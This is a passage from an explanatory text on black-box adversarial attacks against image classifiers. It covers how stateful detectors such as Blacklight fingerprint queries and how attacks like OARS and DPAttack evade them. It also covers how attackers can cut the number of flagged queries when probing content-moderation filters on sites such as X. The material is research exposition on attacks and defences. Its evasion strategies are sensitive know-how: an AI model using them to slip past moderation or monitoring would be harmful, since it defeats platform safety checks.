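2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for large images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 runs of 20.
3. It turns each run into a number with a one-way hash function, which includes a secret value so that attackers can't predict the results.
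4. It keeps the 50 highest-ranking numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if more than 25 of these numbers also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier query.

Changing one rounded value in a CIFAR-10 image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces about a third of one number in the fingerprint. To replace half the fingerprint, an attacker would have to alter about half of the runs, which means changing at least 76 well-spaced values, each by enough to change its rounded value.

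Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets, and it detected every attack before the attack succeeded. On ImageNet, it first flagged HopSkipJump after an average of 7 queries and flagged 98.3% of the attack's queries. It detected the Boundary Attack after 48 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered a false alarm. A million query fingerprints need about 2 gigabytes of storage, and comparing a new query with 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

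The owner must then decide how to handle a flagged query. Banning the account is easy, but a determined attacker has others, and a false alarm would lock out an honest user. Returning misleading answers takes more work and risks giving the attacker some correct ones. Li and colleagues rejected the flagged queries and left the accounts open. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, even when the attacker kept trying.

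An earlier detector, from 2019, shows why it matters to flag nearly every query. It was slower and cleared its records after each detection, because its designers assumed a ban would end the attack. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it flagged fewer than 2% of queries, and attackers who switched accounts and continued succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight also has to clear its records, perhaps once a day, but an attacker who waited for each reset would have needed about three years to complete a HopSkipJump attack.

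Monitoring can wrongly flag honest users as attackers when their images are alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on innocent sequences of 50 images. With its recommended settings for ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 96 of 100 sequences of stills from fixed cameras. Tuning the settings removed all the false alarms but cut the share of attack sequences it caught from 100% to 41%.

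A method published in June 2026 adds a second check to the search for similar queries. After finding a group of at least 15, it takes the model's score for the first image's class on each query and uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether each score is related to the ones before it. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift or follow a pattern, whereas the scores for innocent images should vary independently over time. The method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 innocent ones, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also works for a service that returns only labels, because the owner can still see the scores.

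The assumption about innocent images may not always hold, because the scores of successive frames could also change gradually when someone walks slowly past a camera. The test included footage from only a couple of video collections, so false alarms could be more common in other footage.

Attackers can also adapt to the detector. One method, OARS, first measures how much random noise an attack must add to its queries to avoid being flagged. According to Lee and colleagues, HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on 35% of ImageNet images protected by Blacklight within 50,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack with OARS succeeded on 55%. OARS never succeeded against the first stage of their own detector, which rounds values randomly and more coarsely than Blacklight does. They also evaded Blacklight more simply, by changing one randomly chosen value in every run of pixels by a full rounding step. In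 January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a 0% detection rate for DPAttack against stateful detection.

Detectors that look for similar queries have little evidence to use if an attacker sends very few of them. A transfer attack may need only one query, and someone who trains a surrogate on the target's labels can use thousands of unrelated images. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training to defend against such attacks.

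### When a flagged query can cost an account

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. That is reasonable for a paid prediction service but not for a filter that looks for banned content. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a social media site will simply publish an upload that its filter accepts, whereas an upload that the filter flags may get the user suspended. They write the cost of an attack as

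cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured both numbers for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, treating the original class as the one that gets flagged. The queries are the medians needed to reach an l2 distance of 10 or an l-infinity distance of 8/255:

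| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, partly because about half of the queries in a binary search fall on the flagged side. The attacker can limit each search to one flagged query by starting from the accepted input and moving towards the original in small steps until a query is flagged. If two flagged queries are acceptable, the attacker can use fewer queries overall by taking large steps until the first is flagged, then small steps within the last interval.

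Suppose that "positive" means flagged in the running example, and that the attacker wants to locate the boundary between (0, 0) and (3, 2) as precisely as ten binary-search queries would:

| Method | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 24 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 302 | 1 |

The best choice depends on how many accepted queries the attacker is willing to make to avoid one flagged query. Binary search is best here if that number is below about six. Small steps alone are worthwhile only if it is about 280 or more.

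Counting flagged queries instead of total queries changes the ranking of label-only attacks. About half of the single-label tests in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are flagged, and the attacker can't avoid this without already knowing where the boundary is. OPT, however, can measure a distance to the boundary with only one flagged query if it takes small steps. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a version of OPT redesigned to do this needed fewer flagged queries than the original Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, even though those attacks used fewer queries in total.

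Reducing flagged queries can require many more accepted ones. A redesigned HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries, which would make sense only if one flagged query was about as bad for the attacker as a thousand accepted ones. A redesigned RayS did much better. It needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach an l-infinity distance of 8/255, less than half as many as the original, and made only two to three times as many queries overall. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it reached a median distance of 32/255 with 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original, though changes of that size were noticeable.

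Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this approach gives almost no weight to accepted queries. Their example is X, formerly Twitter, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after roughly 5 to 10 violations. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches a limit, the flagged queries use up about 10 accounts and the accepted ones about 400.

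Their alternative adjusts to any ratio between the costs of flagged and accepted queries. If a flagged query costs ten times as much as an accepted one, the search tests a point one eleventh of the way from the accepted end to the flagged end, instead of halfway. When HopSkipJump estimates a gradient, the modified attack moves the centre of its probes slightly deeper into the accepted region, so that the filter flags fewer of them, and gives each flagged answer more weight. In some settings, these changes reduced the total cost by up to 40%.

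Even the improved attacks may be too easy to detect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries would give defenders ample warning. A site that suspends accounts after ten violations would seriously hinder any attack in the table above. It would hinder the newest attacks less, since DPAttack sometimes succeeds within ten queries in total.
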